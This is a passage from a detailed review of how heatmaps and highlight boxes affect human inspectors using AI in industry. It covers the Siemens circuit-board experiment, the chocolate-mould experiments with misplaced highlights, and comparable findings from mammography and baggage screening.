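| Good | Poor | Show it as a guide to where the defect is, without claiming that it explains the verdict. Use another method to look for shortcuts in the model. |
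| Poor | Good | Keep it from operators and give it to engineers. Find out what the model is using, then correct the training images or the model. |
| Poor | Poor | Discard the highlighting method and try another. Judge the model separately, because its verdicts may still be sound. |

When localisation is poor but faithfulness is good, the builder should first check whether the highlight is just coarse. A Grad-CAM cell that contains a small crack and a lot of intact metal will have a low IoU, although the classifier may be using the crack. In that case, the builder could show the whole cell as an area to search, or use a method with a finer grid. If the highlight is instead on glare or background, a finer grid will only show the wrong evidence more precisely, and the model needs correcting before its highlights can help operators find defects.

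## The Siemens experiment: factory workers with and without heatmaps

A highlight can pass both tests and still leave operators' decisions unchanged. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to show it to only some operators. Senoner and colleagues did this at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021, and released detailed results in a preprint in June 2024. The journal version, Senoner, Schallmoser and Kratzwald (2024), appeared in *Scientific Reports* that December. Its abstract includes the same main figures as the preprint: 9,600 decisions by factory workers and a five-fold fall in the median error rate with heatmaps.

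### Two groups and 200 circuit boards

All 56 people available on one shift took part, including quality engineers and team leaders. They inspected the same 200 photographs of printed circuit boards in random order. The photographs showed four types of board, with 43 good and 7 defective boards of each type, so 28 of the 200 were defective. Each defective board had a component that was missing, incorrect, faulty or the wrong way round.

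The model had learned from 50 photographs of good boards of each type. It used structural similarity to give every new board a quality score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could make mistakes, but not how often it made them. With 90 as the threshold, the model classified 195 of the 200 boards correctly, with 3 false alarms and 2 missed defects.

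The researchers assigned 28 workers at random to each of two groups. Both groups saw the score and a reference image of a good board. One group also saw a heatmap, which was yellow, orange or red where the board differed from good ones and blue where it did not. Workers approved or rejected each board and could not go back to it. They had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per board, which matched normal conditions at the factory. They received their usual pay without a bonus.

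### Results at the factory

The final analysis covers 48 workers, who had worked for 13.8 years on average.

| | Score only (22 workers) | Score and heatmap (26 workers) | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defect detection rate | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct verdicts followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Time per board | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | – |

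The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 3 to 12) and the defect detection rate by 11.0 points (about 4 to 18). A large benefit is therefore likely, but its exact size is uncertain. The five-fold fall in errors reported in the abstract refers to the median error rate. The average error (100% minus balanced accuracy) fell about threefold, from 11.4% to 3.7%.

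The difference in time was not statistically significant. Workers in both groups typically spent about half the time available on each board.

In a questionnaire afterwards, workers with heatmaps rated the model's performance against their expectations at 6.1 out of 7, compared with 5.0 in the other group, although the scores had been identical for both groups. The two groups reported almost the same trust in the model, at 5.0 and 4.9. The questionnaire had more than 30 questions, so the difference in perceived performance may be partly due to chance.

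Senoner and colleagues set rules in advance for excluding workers who ran out of time, approved every board, or did far worse than the rest of their group. These rules excluded six workers from the group without heatmaps and two from the group with them. Most of the six had run out of time, so the comparison of speeds leaves out some of the slowest workers. With all 56 workers, the gains from heatmaps are slightly larger, at 8.1 points for balanced accuracy and 11.6 for defect detection.

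Excluding one worker affected the results more. This worker had heatmaps but did so badly that the rule for extreme results applied. If the analysis includes this worker but still leaves out the other seven, the gain in defect detection drops from 11.0 to 8.6 points and is no longer statistically significant. The gain in balanced accuracy, 6.3 points, remains significant. The change in the group's average implies that this worker found only 8 of the 28 defects. The researchers could not have chosen the rule to suit their results, but a factory's own figures would have to include workers like this one.

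### Where the errors went

Senoner and colleagues attribute the improvement to two changes. Workers with heatmaps followed correct verdicts more often and overruled wrong ones more often. Both percentages rose, but they apply to very different numbers of boards, since each worker saw 195 correct verdicts and only 5 wrong ones. Multiplying the percentages by these numbers gives the average errors per worker:

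| Error | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Overruled a correct verdict | 12.7 | 2.7 |
| Accepted a wrong verdict | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Total | 13.4 | 2.9 |

Workers with heatmaps made an average of 10.5 fewer errors than workers without them. Of this reduction, 95% came from overruling fewer correct verdicts and 5% from catching more of the model's errors.

Balanced accuracy and the defect detection rate also show which boards the workers got wrong, because together they give the share of good boards approved. For workers without heatmaps:

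good boards approved = 2 × 88.6% − 82.0% = 95.2%

With heatmaps, the same calculation gives 99.6%. Applied to 28 defective and 172 good boards, the rates give these approximate averages:

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective boards approved | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Good boards rejected | 8 | 1 | 3 |

The model had correctly failed most of the defective boards that workers without heatmaps approved. These workers accepted an average of only 0.7 wrong verdicts each, so at least 4 of the 5 defects they let through were on boards they approved despite the warning of a score below 90.

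Many of them probably searched the board, found nothing and decided that the model was wrong. Workers with a heatmap knew where to look.

The good boards need another explanation. Workers without heatmaps rejected about 8 of them, and the model had passed at least 7 of those 8. Perhaps workers mistook a harmless difference from the reference image for a defect. If the heatmap was blue there, workers who saw it had a reason to disregard the difference. They would then be relying on the absence of a mark rather than checking a marked spot. Relying on the absence of a mark worked well here because 169 of the model's 171 passes were correct.

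A worker who always followed the model's score would have made only 5 errors, with a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. That is 7.0 points better than the average worker without a heatmap and 0.7 points worse than the average worker with one. The heatmaps therefore helped mainly by stopping experienced workers from doing worse than the model. Telling workers that the model was right 97.5% of the time might have had a similar effect, but the experiment did not test this. Doing so would also have encouraged them to accept the model's five wrong verdicts.

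Still, 19 of the 26 workers with heatmaps did better than the model. On average they found no more defects than it did, so the group's advantage came from approving good boards that the model had rejected. This saves the factory from scrapping good products but does not reduce how many defects reach customers.

### The model's five errors

The 22 workers without heatmaps each judged 5 boards that the model had judged wrongly, for a total of 110 decisions. They overruled the model in 95 of these and left its error uncorrected in 15. Workers with heatmaps made 130 such decisions, overruling the model in 126 and leaving its error uncorrected in 4.

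The statistical test compares workers and finds a significant difference. This suggests that other workers at the factory would also do better with heatmaps on these five boards. It provides much less evidence about other errors the model might make, because all 130 decisions were about the same five boards. Given the published totals, all 15 uncorrected errors in the group without heatmaps could even have been on one difficult board that 15 of the 22 workers got wrong.

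Workers with heatmaps usually caught the two defects that the model had missed. The boards with these defects account for 52 of the 130 decisions. Even if all 4 uncorrected errors were on these boards, workers found the missed defect in 48 of the 52 decisions, or 92%. Without heatmaps, the same reasoning gives at least 29 of 44, or 66%.

The heatmap may have helped workers catch these misses because, at Siemens, it also covered boards that the model passed. A highlight that appears only on failed products gives no help with a miss. A structural similarity score usually averages over the whole image, so a small defect on an otherwise normal board may hardly lower it, but the defect can still appear as a red spot on the heatmap. If that happened on the two missed boards, workers had a location to check although the score was above 90. They may also have found the defects by comparing the board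 with the reference image, as most workers without heatmaps must have done.

### People without factory experience

Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment in July 2021 with people in the United States recruited through MTurk, Amazon's online job marketplace. Participants saw the same 200 boards with the same scores and heatmaps, and could earn a bonus for finding defects. The analysis included 430 of the 861 people who started. Many of the others failed the tutorial, ran out of time or did not finish.

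This version had a third group, who saw only the board and the reference image. The researchers had designed a screen for such a group but did not include one at Siemens, because with only 56 workers available, a third group would have made the two main groups too small. The factory experiment therefore cannot show how well the workers would have done without any model.

| Non-experts | Balanced accuracy | Defect detection rate |
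|---|---|---|
| No model (142 people) | 72.4% | 53.6% |
| Score only (151 people) | 81.4% | 66.4% |
| Score and heatmap (137 people) | 87.6% | 77.7% |

The score raised balanced accuracy by 9.0 points, and the heatmap added 6.2 more. So the heatmap helped people who knew little about circuit boards almost as much as it helped factory workers. The reference image probably made this possible. Experience still mattered, because non-experts with heatmaps did slightly worse than Siemens workers without them. They also did much worse than the model alone.

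The pattern of errors was similar to that at the factory. Non-experts with heatmaps made about 5 fewer errors each than those with only the score, and nearly nine-tenths of this improvement came from following correct verdicts more often. They also overruled 79.1% of wrong verdicts, compared with 65.8% for the score-only group. This confirms the factory result with many more people, but the AI's five wrong verdicts were the same in both experiments.

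The score's larger contribution fits with a wider review of studies on classification tasks, Haag (2025), *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*. People did better with models that came with explanations, but the explanations were not the decisive reason. Their effect also varied with the studies' risk of bias. A longer version, Haag (2026), covers 4,589 participants and describes the evidence as inconsistent, with some studies reporting improvements and others no effect or harm. The circuit-board experiments are among the more favourable results, since heatmaps clearly helped beyond the score.

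### Radiologists and lung lesions

The same paper reports an experiment with 113 radiologists in the United States in early 2024. Each examined 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lung lesion, and decided whether a lesion was visible. All the radiologists saw a classifier's score, and 52 also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap. The classifier had a balanced accuracy of 82.2%, much lower than the circuit-board model's. Both models made five errors, but the classifier made its five (3 false alarms and 2 misses) on only 50 images.

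| Radiologists | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Lesions detected | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct verdicts followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong verdicts overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heatmap improved balanced accuracy by 4.7 points, even though radiologists who saw it corrected a smaller share of the model's errors. They overruled 132 of 260 wrong verdicts, compared with 176 of 305 for those without it. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for this difference, and with five images it could easily be due to chance. But it doesn't support the idea that heatmaps help people catch a model's errors.

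The improvement came entirely from radiologists following correct verdicts more often. With the heatmap, each radiologist overruled about 4.4 fewer correct verdicts and accepted about 0.3 more incorrect ones, on average. Radiologists with heatmaps detected the same share of lesions as those without, but less often judged that a healthy patient had one.

At least two-thirds of the wrong verdicts the radiologists accepted must have been false alarms, in which the model reported a lesion in a healthy lung. The radiologists accepted an average of 2.1 wrong verdicts each without heatmaps and 2.5 with them. Based on the detection rate, they overlooked an average of only 0.7 lesions each, so they can have accepted at most that many of the model's misses.

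A false alarm is harder to dismiss on an X-ray than on a circuit board. Good boards of one type look the same, so a worker can compare the marked area with a reference image and see that nothing is wrong. Healthy lungs differ from one another, and the radiologists had no reference image. A heatmap that highlighted a harmless shadow may have made it seem more suspicious. A missed lesion can also delay cancer treatment, which Senoner and colleagues give as the reason radiologists in both groups were cautious.

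Many factory products are more like the X-rays than the circuit boards in this respect. Wood, leather and cast metal vary naturally, so an operator may have no exact reference for a particular piece. On such products, a heatmap could make operators better at following the model without helping them correct its mistakes.

### What the results mean for other factories

In both experiments, 14% of the images showed a defect or lesion, far more than the participants would normally see. Senoner and colleagues argue that this probably had little effect on their findings, because both groups saw the same images. That is a good reason to think the comparison was fair, but it does not show that the benefit would be the same on a normal production line.

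Suppose only 10 of 1,000 boards on a production line are defective and the model's error rates stay the same. The model would correctly fail about 9 boards and raise about 17 false alarms, so two-thirds of its fails would be wrong. In the experiment, only 3 of its 29 fails were wrong. Workers in the experiment could do well by believing nearly every fail, but workers on this line would have to dismiss most of them. In the solder-joint inspection that Pfab and Rothering describe, also at Siemens, about 99% of the fails were false alarms. The experiment's evidence on how well heatmaps help workers dismiss false alarms comes from three boards.

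If the workers' own error rates also stayed the same, those without heatmaps would reject about 48 good boards per 1,000 and approve about 2 defective ones. With heatmaps, they would reject about 4 good boards and approve about 1 defective one. Most of the benefit would then come from rejecting fewer good boards. But workers may behave differently when defects are rare, and the experiment lasted no more than 35 minutes, so it cannot show whether they would still check the heatmap carefully after weeks of use or towards the end of a long shift.

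The factory also suited this kind of model. The experiment took place at one site, with boards that all looked alike apart from their defects, and structural similarity works well under these conditions. The model was right far more often than many industrial systems are. Senoner and colleagues do not report how often the heatmap marked the actual defect on a board that the model rightly failed, so the results do not show what workers do when a highlight is in the wrong place.

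The experiment also cannot show whether the heatmaps helped by explaining the model's verdict or just by showing workers where to look. A plain circle around the same area might have helped just as much, even if the workers did not know how the model had chosen it. To find out, researchers would need a third group that saw such a circle.

This distinction matters little to a factory that only wants better decisions about its boards, since the workers did better either way. It matters more to a factory that wants to use a different highlighting method. At Siemens, the score and the heatmap both measured how far a board differed from good ones, so the heatmap was closely related to the verdict and could also show where the defect was. An attribution map from a classifier may not do either of these things. If the workers benefited mainly from seeing where the defect was, a map that is faithful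 to the classifier but marks the wrong part of the board would not give them the same benefit.

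## The chocolate-mould experiments: what happens when the highlight is wrong

The Siemens results don't show what people do when a highlight is in the wrong place. Müller and colleagues designed their two chocolate experiments to find out, and included enough examples of each kind of error to measure its effect separately. They released a preprint in 2023 and published the peer-reviewed version in 2024 in a journal on human factors in manufacturing.

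### Verdicts and boxes placed by hand

Each experiment had 30 participants from a volunteer pool at TU Dresden, a German university. Their average age was 25. For each mould, they saw the verdict for 1.5 seconds and then the 81 chocolate bars. They had five seconds to keep or discard the mould by pressing a key, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

Every participant inspected two sets of moulds with AI support, one with only the verdict and one with the red boxes as well. Both sets contained the same number of each of the five cases, and half the participants started with the set that had boxes. A set had 90 moulds in the first experiment and 150 in the second.

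The researchers wrote the simulated verdicts and placed the boxes themselves because they needed a fixed number of each case, and real models and highlighting methods can be unpredictable. For example, a real system might have misplaced its highlights mainly on faint defects, making it impossible to tell whether the wrong box or the faint defect caused the errors. The researchers could instead spread the types of defect evenly over the cases. They also kept every misplaced box at least a few bars away from the defect, so the experiments do not cover near misses, where someone checking the box might notice the defect beside it.

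The first experiment used six types of defect on a photograph with uneven lighting, and participants could call up a picture of an intact mould for comparison. Some defects were obvious and others very hard to see, which made the results difficult to interpret. For the second experiment, the researchers used only fractures, the hardest type, and copied one chocolate bar into all 81 positions to make the lighting uniform. They also removed the comparison picture.

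### Errors in the five cases

The table shows how often participants made the wrong decision. In the first three cases, an error means keeping a defective mould, and in the other two it means discarding a good one.

| Case | Share of moulds | First experiment, verdict only | First experiment, with boxes | Second experiment, verdict only | Second experiment, with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 46.7% | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
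| Misplaced highlight | 10% | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Miss | 10% | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| False alarm | 10% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Correct rejection | 23.3% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

In the verdict-only columns, the "misplaced highlight" moulds had no box. Participants saw a correct "fail" verdict, as they did with correct detections. The results for these moulds therefore show how people would have done without the wrong box.

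Only the changes for correct detections and misplaced highlights were statistically significant. A correct box almost eliminated errors on fractures, but a misplaced box made people keep more than half of the moulds that the model had correctly rejected.

In the second experiment, a misplaced box cancelled the benefit of a correct verdict. Without boxes, people overlooked 43.1% of defects when the message wrongly said the chocolate was okay and 29.3% when it correctly said the chocolate was faulty. With boxes, they overlooked about as many defects when the message correctly said the chocolate was faulty but the box was misplaced as when it wrongly said the chocolate was okay.

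The 7.8-point rise for misses in the second experiment could be due to chance. With 30 people, a modest harm is also possible, although eye tracking showed that participants looked at missed defects just as often with boxes available as without.

Boxes did not increase errors on false alarms, and they sped up these decisions by 0.5 seconds in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second. Müller and colleagues contrast this result with earlier research in which false alarms were often the most harmful kind of error. They attribute the difference to how easy it is to recognise an intact chocolate bar once someone looks at it.

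Participants also approved good moulds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds faster when boxes were available, although no box appeared on these moulds in either set. The researchers suggest that people found the absence of a box reassuring. This reassurance could be dangerous when the AI misses a defect, but participants had already found many of the missed defects before it might have taken effect.

### Where people looked

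People took about as long to decide on moulds with a misplaced box as on the same kind of mould without one. The average went from 1.6 to 1.7 seconds in the first experiment and from 3.1 to 2.9 in the second, and neither difference was significant. A factory that measured only decision times might conclude that its operators were searching as thoroughly as before.

The eye tracker showed that they were not. The table covers only the moulds with misplaced highlights. "Rest of the mould" means everything except the defect and the boxed area.

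| Misplaced highlights | First experiment, verdict only | First experiment, with boxes | Second experiment, verdict only | Second experiment, with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the rest of the mould | 1.2 s | 0.7 s | 2.6 s | 1.6 s |
| Moulds on which people looked at the defect | 85.8% | 75.5% | 74.9% | 53.6% |
| Moulds wrongly kept | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |

People spent part of their time examining the box and then cut short their search of the other bars, so they looked at the actual defect less often.

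Most of the additional errors occurred because people did not look at the defects. In the first experiment, the share of defects that people looked at fell by 10.3 points and errors rose by 10.2 points. In the second, the share fell by 21.3 points and errors rose by 24.8. If people had looked at the defects but misjudged them, errors would have risen without a similar fall in the share looked at. Some errors did happen that way. In the second experiment, people with boxes failed to look at 46.4% of these defects but kept 54.1% of the moulds, so in at least 7.7% of cases they looked at or very near the defect and still kept the mould.

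In the second experiment, boxes also cut the time spent searching the rest of the mould on false alarms, from 3.9 to 2.1 seconds. The shorter search did no harm in these cases, because there was no defect to find.

When the highlights were misplaced, people erred by overruling the model's correct verdicts. Müller and colleagues found little sign of over-reliance in the usual sense of accepting whatever the model reported. Anyone who had accepted every fail verdict would have judged all the moulds with misplaced highlights correctly.

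### Differences between people

Participants varied widely around these averages. After finding the boxed bar intact, some searched the rest of the mould at length, a few hardly searched it, and most were somewhere in between, with no clear division into careful and careless inspectors. Participants rarely decided to keep a mould without looking outside the box at all, though this was more common in the harder second experiment.

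In the second experiment, individual error rates on moulds with misplaced highlights covered almost the whole possible range, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Each person saw only 15 such moulds, so some variation would arise by chance, but if everyone had had the same 54% chance of error, the standard deviation would have been only about 13 points. People evidently differed in how they handled a misplaced highlight. Those who kept many of these moulds also tended to decide quickly, a link that the researchers did not find in the first experiment.

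The average effect is therefore a poor guide for a plant with three inspectors. Misplaced highlights might hardly affect one inspector but lead another to approve most of the defective items on which they appear.

### Why the overall result depends on the mix

The same data can show that the boxes helped a great deal or that they made no difference:

| Errors | First experiment, verdict only | First experiment, with boxes | Second experiment, verdict only | Second experiment, with boxes |
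|---|---|---|---|---|
| All moulds together | 14.3% | 8.7% | 24.3% | 12.5% |
| Average of the five cases | 13.9% | 13.5% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

The first row weights each case by the number of moulds it covers. Per 100 moulds in the second experiment, boxes prevented about 14 errors on the 47 correct detections and caused between two and three on the 10 misplaced highlights. The second row weights all five cases equally, as if the system misplaced a highlight as often as it placed one correctly, and the gains and losses almost cancel out.

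The second row suits the researchers' question of how the effect differs between cases. The first is closer to what a factory needs, but only if the factory's system makes the same errors in the same proportions, which the researchers chose themselves. They count 70% of the simulated outcomes as correct, but the verdict was right on 80% of moulds, because a fail verdict with a misplaced highlight is still a correct verdict.

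Someone who always followed the verdict would therefore have made errors on 20% of moulds. In the second experiment, people made more errors than this when they saw only the verdict, and fewer when they also saw boxes. Workers at Siemens showed a similar pattern without and with heatmaps. In the first experiment, people also inspected some moulds without any AI. Compared with these, showing the verdict reduced errors only when it came with boxes.

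This benefit is larger than earlier research would suggest. Müller and colleagues cite a review which found that automated aids tend to stop helping once their accuracy falls below about 70%. Their system was about 70% accurate and still halved the errors in the second experiment, probably because false alarms on chocolate were easy to dismiss.

### How many misplaced highlights are too many

A factory can use the error rates to estimate how often highlights can be misplaced before they do more harm than good. The calculation concerns only defective products that the model fails, because boxes had no significant effect on errors in the other cases. Let q be the share of these correct fails that have a misplaced highlight, b the reduction in errors when the highlight is correct, and c the increase when it is misplaced. Showing highlights reduces errors overall if:

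(1 − q) × b > q × c

The two sides are equal when q = b / (b + c). This is the break-even share:

first experiment: 14.3 / (14.3 + 10.2) = 58%

second experiment: 30.8 / (30.8 + 24.8) = 55%

In both experiments, the actual share was about 18%, so the boxes prevented far more errors than they caused. The break-even shares were similar even though the second task was much harder, because harder defects increased both the benefit of a correct box and the harm from a misplaced one by roughly the same factor.

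At a share of 55%, highlights on defective products would be wrong more often than right. No factory should take this as a target. The calculation assumes that people would keep using the boxes the same way, but operators who saw mostly wrong boxes would probably start to ignore them, and both the benefit and the harm would shrink. The estimate is also imprecise. In the first experiment, the published significance level implies that the true harm from a misplaced box was probably between 2 and 18 points. Even if the benefit was exactly 14.3 points, the break-even share could be anywhere from 44% to 86%.

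The calculation also treats every overlooked defect as equally serious. Suppose a model inspects metal plates and highlights stains correctly but often misplaces the highlight on hairline cracks. A customer may complain about a stain, but a cracked plate may break. If an overlooked defect costs w times as much when the highlight is misplaced as when it is correct, the break-even share becomes:

q = b / (b + w × c)

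| Relative cost of a defect overlooked with a misplaced highlight (w) | Break-even share, first experiment | Break-even share, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74% | 71% |
| 1 | 58% | 55% |
| 2 | 41% | 38% |
| 5 | 22% | 20% |
| 10 | 12% | 11% |

In the invented batch, 4 of the 16 correct fails had a misplaced highlight. At the second experiment's error rates, operators shown highlights would overlook 3.7 fewer defects among the other 12 and 1.0 more among these 4. The plant would benefit unless overlooking one of the 4 cost at least 3.7 times as much as overlooking one of the 12. That is quite possible if the 4 were cracks and the 12 were stains, in which case the plant might do better to show highlights for stains only.

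A plant has to know its own misplaced-highlight rate to use the formula, and published research gives little indication of what to expect. Jia and colleagues observe that papers on industrial inspection overwhelmingly present heatmaps as illustrations, using pictures where the method marks the right region. A few such pictures do not show how often it marks the wrong one.

### How far the results apply

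Few participants are likely to have resembled experienced inspectors. An inspector who knows where fractures tend to form might search those places whatever the box shows, but experience with a reliable system could also make an inspector stop searching sooner. The experiments do not show which effect would be stronger. In the second experiment, the researchers replaced two participants who could hardly find any fractures without a box, so the results describe people who could do the task at least somewhat.

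The five-second limit probably mattered. Looking directly at all 81 bars in that time meant examining 16 per second, and people who examined a boxed bar first had less time for the others. In the second experiment, participants took an average of 4.1 seconds on moulds with a false alarm but no box, which is close to the limit. With 20 seconds per mould, they might have searched the rest after finding the boxed bar intact. Many production lines impose such limits, but the size of the harm may depend on how strict the limit is.

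Two-thirds of the moulds were defective, far more than on most lines. Müller and colleagues point out that faults can be frequent in food production, and that a person who reviews only uncertain cases may also see many defects. Where defects are rare, false alarms usually far outnumber misplaced highlights. The ratio is 49 to 4 in the invented batch, but it was one to one in the experiments. With more false alarms, operators would have better reason to approve a product once they had found the highlighted area intact. They might then search the rest even less, which would increase the harm from each misplaced highlight. But operators who expect few defects may also overlook more of them without a highlight, which would increase the benefit of a correct one. The break-even share could therefore move in either direction.

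Nobody told the participants how often the verdicts or boxes would be wrong. The researchers suggest that people may not have realised that a correct verdict can come with a wrong highlight, and that users should learn this. Practice alone may not teach them. Someone who finds the boxed bar intact and keeps the mould never sees the defect elsewhere in it, and will remember the case as a correctly handled false alarm. Operators would need to hear about defects that turned up later in those moulds.

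The simulated boxes were also all the same size, and the correct ones were centred exactly on the defect. A real heatmap may instead cover several areas with different strengths, and people might be less inclined to treat a diffuse patch as all of the model's evidence.

### Later experiments on industrial tasks

Each chocolate mould had at most one defect. Müller and colleagues also describe a related study from 2023 in which moulds had several defects and the highlights marked only some of them. A small group of participants stopped looking once they had seen a highlighted defect. Stopping early does not affect the decision to discard the mould, but it would matter if the operator had to count or repair the defects, or report their types so that someone could fix the machine.

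Correct highlights may also change how serious a defect seems. In *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, Müller showed people images of faulty chocolate bars and asked whether to keep or discard each one. Half of the images had a heatmap showing what had led an algorithm to judge the bar faulty. The heatmaps did not make people discard more bars overall, although the 2023 paper had raised the possibility that highlights would make people reject more borderline products. With the heatmap, people discarded more bars when the fault was large and inconspicuous, and fewer when it was smaller but more noticeable. These shifts occurred only when people relied on the heatmap without looking at the original image. The conference abstract does not give the size of the shifts, but they are a reason to keep the original image easy to view.

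People shown highlights also searched less in a task outside visual inspection. *Do Users Exploit XAI-saliency Maps in AI-supported Decision Making?* (Azadi, Schobesberger and colleagues, 2025) tested ten people on a maintenance task from textile fibre production, with 20 decisions. Those who saw attribution maps looked less at the data the model had used and trusted the model more. Their decisions were also somewhat closer to those of experts, and the maps did not slow them down significantly. Ten people are too few to establish any of this, and the experiment did not compare correct maps with wrong ones. It adds some support to the idea that people partly look at the highlight instead of examining the evidence themselves, which helps them as long as the highlight is right.

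*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a broader review of 68 user studies of attribution maps for images, supports the same condition. It excluded studies with simulated AI, so it does not cover the chocolate experiments. When people had to judge the image, as an operator inspecting a product does, maps helped only when the model was correct. When people had to judge the model, for instance by predicting its errors, maps usually helped more when the model was wrong. An engineer looking for a flaw in the model is doing this second kind of task.

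## Evidence from medicine, baggage screening and general image tasks

The chocolate experiments used volunteers, a simulated model and a single product. Researchers in medicine and security have studied marks on images for at least three decades, often testing professionals. Their results help show whether misplaced highlights cause the same trouble elsewhere.

Some of these studies compare people who see marks with people who have no computer help, so any effect could come from the warning itself or from its location. Others give everyone the model's verdict and show one group a highlight as well, as was done at Siemens. Only this design separates the effect of the highlight from that of the verdict.

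### Cancers that the computer marks wrongly or not at all

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software places prompts on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, wherever it finds a possible sign of cancer. A trained reader then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues studied what readers do when the software is wrong in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004). They chose 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, placed prompts only in the wrong area on 11 and placed none on the other 9.

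Twenty readers who judged these cases with the prompts recalled only 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% in an earlier trial of the same software. To find out whether the prompts or the difficulty of the cases explained the lower rate, the team gave 19 other readers the same cases without prompts. The table shows the share of correct decisions, which means recalling a woman with cancer or not recalling a healthy one.

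| Case | With prompts | Without prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% | −9 points |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong area | 53% | 66% | −13 points |
| Cancer, unmarked | 21% | 46% | −25 points |
| Healthy, with a prompt | 92% | 87% | +5 points |
| Healthy, unmarked | 94% | 88% | +6 points |

The differences are statistically significant for wrongly marked and unmarked cancers, but not for correctly marked ones. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images. Without them, the difference is 12 points for wrongly marked cancers and 21 points for unmarked ones, and both remain significant.

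The prompts may not account for the whole gap, because the team could not assign readers to the two groups at random. Readers with prompts did somewhat worse even on the correctly marked cancers and recalled fewer healthy women, so they seem to have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If that reluctance explains 9 points in every row, misplaced prompts account for only about 4 points and missing prompts for about 16. This correction is crude, since the three groups of cancers differed in difficulty, but it suggests that the evidence of harm is firmer for missing prompts than for misplaced ones. Weaker qualifications probably do not explain the poor results, because 12 of the 20 readers with prompts were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without.

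In the earlier trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without prompts, and the prompts had no significant effect on average accuracy. But readers changed their decision on about 28% of cases between the two occasions. When they were unsure about a healthy woman, they tended to judge her more correctly with the software's help. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that the absence of a prompt reassured them. The software placed about two prompts on an average case, many of them on harmless features, so a reader could learn more from a missing prompt than from a prompt. The same reassurance would do harm if the software had missed a cancer.

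Readers were also poor at noticing that the software had become less reliable. All 20 had taken part in the earlier trial, where it missed about 30% of the cancers. In the new set it missed two-thirds. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before. Five found the prompts more useful than in the trial because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

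*The message matters* reviews several laboratory experiments with mammograms, which show a similar pattern. People miss fewer cancers when the software marks them correctly. When it fails to mark a cancer, or marks only other areas, people miss that cancer more often than they would without the software. Incorrect cues also lead people to recall more healthy women for further tests.

Part of the harm may arise after a person has found the cancer. In an experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless lump when an incorrect cue was present. The same laboratory found this effect in some, but not all, of its other experiments. Similarly, a factory operator who sees a faint scratch away from the highlight could take the lack of a mark as a sign that the scratch is acceptable.

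Delaying the cues can reduce these errors. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, some participants searched each mammogram without help, then saw the cues and could change their answer. They missed fewer cancers overall than participants who saw the cues from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. When the cue was correct, however, they missed 11% of cancers, compared with 6% for participants who saw the cues from the start, so the overall gain must have come from images on which the cue was wrong or missing.

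Alberdi and colleagues also told their readers to study the films before looking at the prompts, but the prompts were on a paper printout beside the films. Telling people to search first may be less effective than using software that hides the marks until they have answered.

### Telling screeners that a target is present or showing them where

Airport screeners search X-ray images of luggage for weapons and explosives. Goh and colleagues (2005) and Chavaillaz and colleagues (2018) compared indirect cues, which only warn that a target is present, with direct cues, which also show where it is. Müller and colleagues drew on both studies to design the chocolate experiments.

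Goh and colleagues, among others, found that people given an indirect cue keep searching for themselves. In Müller and colleagues' summary of this research, highly reliable direct cues typically improve performance compared with both indirect cues and no cues. Chavaillaz and colleagues, among others, found that less reliable cues may bring no benefit.

Showing a location did not help people notice when the cue was wrong. Goh and colleagues found that screeners were more likely to miss a target if the cue pointed somewhere else. Other researchers have reported the same effect, known as attentional tunnelling, in endoscopic surgery and in searches for military targets in terrain. An indirect cue gives no location, so it cannot draw attention to the wrong part of a bag, though it can still mislead a screener about whether the bag is dangerous.

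The conditions that make a direct cue most useful also make its errors more harmful. Reliable cues improve performance, but people depend on them more and make more mistakes on the rare occasions when a cue is wrong. When targets are harder to find, accurate cues help more and misplaced cues do more harm, as the chocolate experiments showed with less visible defects. If greater reliability also makes factory operators more dependent on cues, a plant that improves its highlighting will have fewer misplaced marks, but its operators may miss a larger share of the defects that are marked in the wrong place.

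The effect of cues also depends on people's ability. In baggage screening, cues helped most when people were inexperienced or the targets were hard to tell from harmless objects. In mammography, a further analysis by Alberdi and colleagues in 2008 found that cues improved the performance of less able readers and worsened that of the most able. The average effect in a group can therefore be close to zero even when cues affect nearly everyone in it.

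### Highlights for a wrong diagnosis

The studies of prompts and cues concern targets that the system failed to mark. A model can also give a wrong diagnosis and highlight the irrelevant evidence it relied on. In principle, a faithful highlight should expose the error.

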